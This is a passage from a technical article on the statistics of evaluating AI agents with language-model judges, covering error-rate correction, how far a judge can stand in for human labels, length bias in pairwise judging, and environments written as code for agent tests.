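$$\begin{aligned}\ell={}&n_{11}\ln(\pi t)+n_{10}\ln(\pi(1-t))+n_{01}\ln((1-\pi)f)\\&+n_{00}\ln((1-\pi)(1-f))+\tilde n_1\ln q+\tilde n_0\ln(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

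The four $n$ counts come from runs that both a person and the evaluator have labelled. For example, $n_{01}$ is the number that the person passed and the evaluator flagged. The last two count the flagged and unflagged runs that only the evaluator has labelled.

The method's new constraint keeps each error rate within a plausible range estimated from the labelled runs. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 10 of 100 sound runs, the default 75% range for $f$ would be roughly 7% to 14%. The range narrows as people label more runs. The method also keeps the failure rate between 0 and 100%, so it can't return a negative rate.

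The constraint reduces noise but can introduce bias if the true error rate lies outside the range. In the tests, the mean squared error, which includes both noise and bias, was up to about 9% lower than with the competing methods. A version that sorts runs by the judge's confidence and treats each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. Where noise causes most of the error, these gains are equivalent to adding about 10% and 40% more human labels.

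These are useful savings, but the main tests on real data used judges much larger than the models they judged. Llama-3.1-8B judged a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B judged Alpaca-7B. Evaluating a new frontier agent is harder. Shen and colleagues also show that when the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, an error in the true-positive rate $t$ causes $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times as much bias as an equal error in the false-positive rate $f$. At a 1% failure rate, an error in $f$ therefore causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in $t$.

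### Old error rates on a new agent

Labelling is expensive, so a tester may want to measure the evaluator's error rates once and reuse them for the next agent. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when agents fail at different rates, provided the evaluator's verdict depends only on whether the run is sound. But evaluators tend to miss a larger share of strong models' mistakes than of weaker models', which violates this condition.

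Suppose an evaluator catches 85% of the old agent's failures but only 40% of the new agent's, and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs from both. If the new agent fails 5% of the time, the evaluator flags 11.5% of its runs. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the old agent gives an estimated failure rate of 2%, less than half the true rate.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured the effect on coding agents, using software tests to decide whether each patch worked. Three judges assessed 35 versions of one agent, including 20 pairs of successive versions, on 250 tasks. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 points without correction to 19.5. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, judges accepted more failed patches from the more capable versions (average rank correlation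 0.94). The software tests may be wrong about some patches, and Li has not yet had people review them.

The damage is greatest when the evaluator is weak, because the formula divides any mismatch by $t-f$. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the equivalent of $t-f$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring $t-f$ separately for each model and reusing error rates only if the values are close, which requires labelling some of every new agent's runs.

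### How many human labels can a judge save?

Even with fresh labels for every agent, there is a limit to how much an evaluator can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a tester with a few human labels and any number of verdicts from a judge. They ask how many human labels alone would give the same precision. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human labels and verdicts, the best unbiased method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

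$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so $\tau_{\max}$ is at most 2. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many verdicts it produces.

For example, suppose an agent fails 1% of the time and a judge is wrong 1% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and all its errors are false alarms. Half its flags are then false, and $\rho^2$ is just under 0.5. If some of its errors are missed failures instead, the correlation is lower.

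For the evaluator with rates of 85% and 10%, the limits are:

| Agent's failure rate | Agent's success rate | Judge's agreement with people | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 88.8% | 204 |
| 5% | 95% | 89.8% | 129 |
| 1% | 99% | 90.0% | 106 |

In the first row, the judge agrees with people more often than the agent succeeds, so the theorem doesn't apply and the limit is slightly above 200. In the last row, the judge agrees with people 90% of the time but is almost useless for estimating the failure rate.

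The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, randomly sampled runs and an unbiased method. It also treats success at the task and accuracy at judging it as comparable. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found limits below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little, but the limit stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

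Later work finds ways around the theorem without contradicting it. Shen and colleagues' method accepts some bias, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A judge can also help more if checking work is easier than doing it. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could reduce the number of human labels needed to as little as a quarter.

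Testers can also choose which runs people read. If people read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs, and testers weight each group by its true size, each label is worth about 2.3 labels on randomly chosen runs at a 1% failure rate, compared with at most 1.06 under random sampling. The evaluator finds likely failures, which it does well, and people decide which are real. This method also doesn't depend on old error rates.

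To compare two agent versions, people can label both versions' runs on the same tasks. Li recommends these paired audits over relying on the language-model judge alone. Adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

### When a judge's bias is impossible to measure

Some testers ask a judge which of two outputs is better, then try to subtract known biases, such as a liking for wordy answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone don't contain the information needed to do this. In the usual model,

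$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\theta_a-\theta_b+c(x_a-x_b)+\kappa]}}$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if it is wordy and 0 if it is not, $c$ is the judge's liking for wordiness and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add some amount $\delta$ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. Every probability stays the same. The verdicts therefore can't distinguish a judge that overrates wordy answers from a fair judge of wordy answers that really are better.

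Collecting more comparisons doesn't help determine $c$. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons added no information about it. A method that reports a "debiased" score in effect assumes that wordiness and quality are unrelated. On sets of answers built to make that true, the correction raised the share of the best answers that five of the cheaper judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, where people tended to prefer longer ones, it made the ranking worse.

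One solution is to show the judge a short and a wordy version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them reveals the bias. Swapping the order of the answers reveals $\kappa$ in the same way. The other solution is to collect a few trusted labels and use the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 labels it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

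Stronger judges needed less correction. Most of the leading models found all the best answers without it, although Xu and colleagues tested some of them on only one to three sets. This supports the claim that evaluators improve, at least for this bias and this fairly easy task.

The proof concerns rankings, but a tester can also use the first solution with pass-or-fail verdicts. In the landlord test, the tester would give the evaluator the same trajectory twice, once with a short closing message and once with a long, confident one. If the verdict changes, the evaluator is responding to the writing.

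### Letting the model write the program

A tester can avoid many emulator errors by having a language model write the environment as code before the test starts. EnvScaler and similar systems work this way. For the landlord test, the model would write a short program that stores the payees and the balance, rejects unknown payees and subtracts £950 after the transfer. During the test, this program would handle the calls instead of a language model.

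Running a tool's code is attractive because it gives the right answer every time, whereas the emulators in EnvSimBench often got the state wrong even with that code in their prompts. The account balance also stays consistent however long the run is, so errors don't build up. Another program can check the account at the end, which leaves the evaluator with fewer questions to judge.

The code can still be wrong about the real bank, for instance by treating a required payment reference as optional in every run. Such an error is easier to fix than an emulator's occasional slips, because a tester can find it once, correct it and rerun the test. But finding it means comparing the code with the real tool, which requires access to the tool or good records of its behavior. Setup is also slower than with an emulator, since each new tool needs code, starting data and checks. The code may also return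 an error for an unexpected call, where an emulator would have improvised an answer.

Code suits tools with clear rules and structured data, such as payments, bookings, calendars and file systems. It works much less well for a search engine, whose results depend on the contents of the web, or for an inbox where people write back. Tools with undocumented behaviour are also hard to emulate in code, because the model has no rules to write down.

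Many tests need both kinds of tool. A program can keep the balance and the list of payees while a language model writes the landlord's emails. The emails may still be unrealistic, but the model can't change the balance by mistake.

With this approach, future models could improve emulated tests by writing better programs, even if they were no better at predicting a tool's responses. Testers could also check each program before any agent used it, which they can't do with responses that a model makes up during the run.
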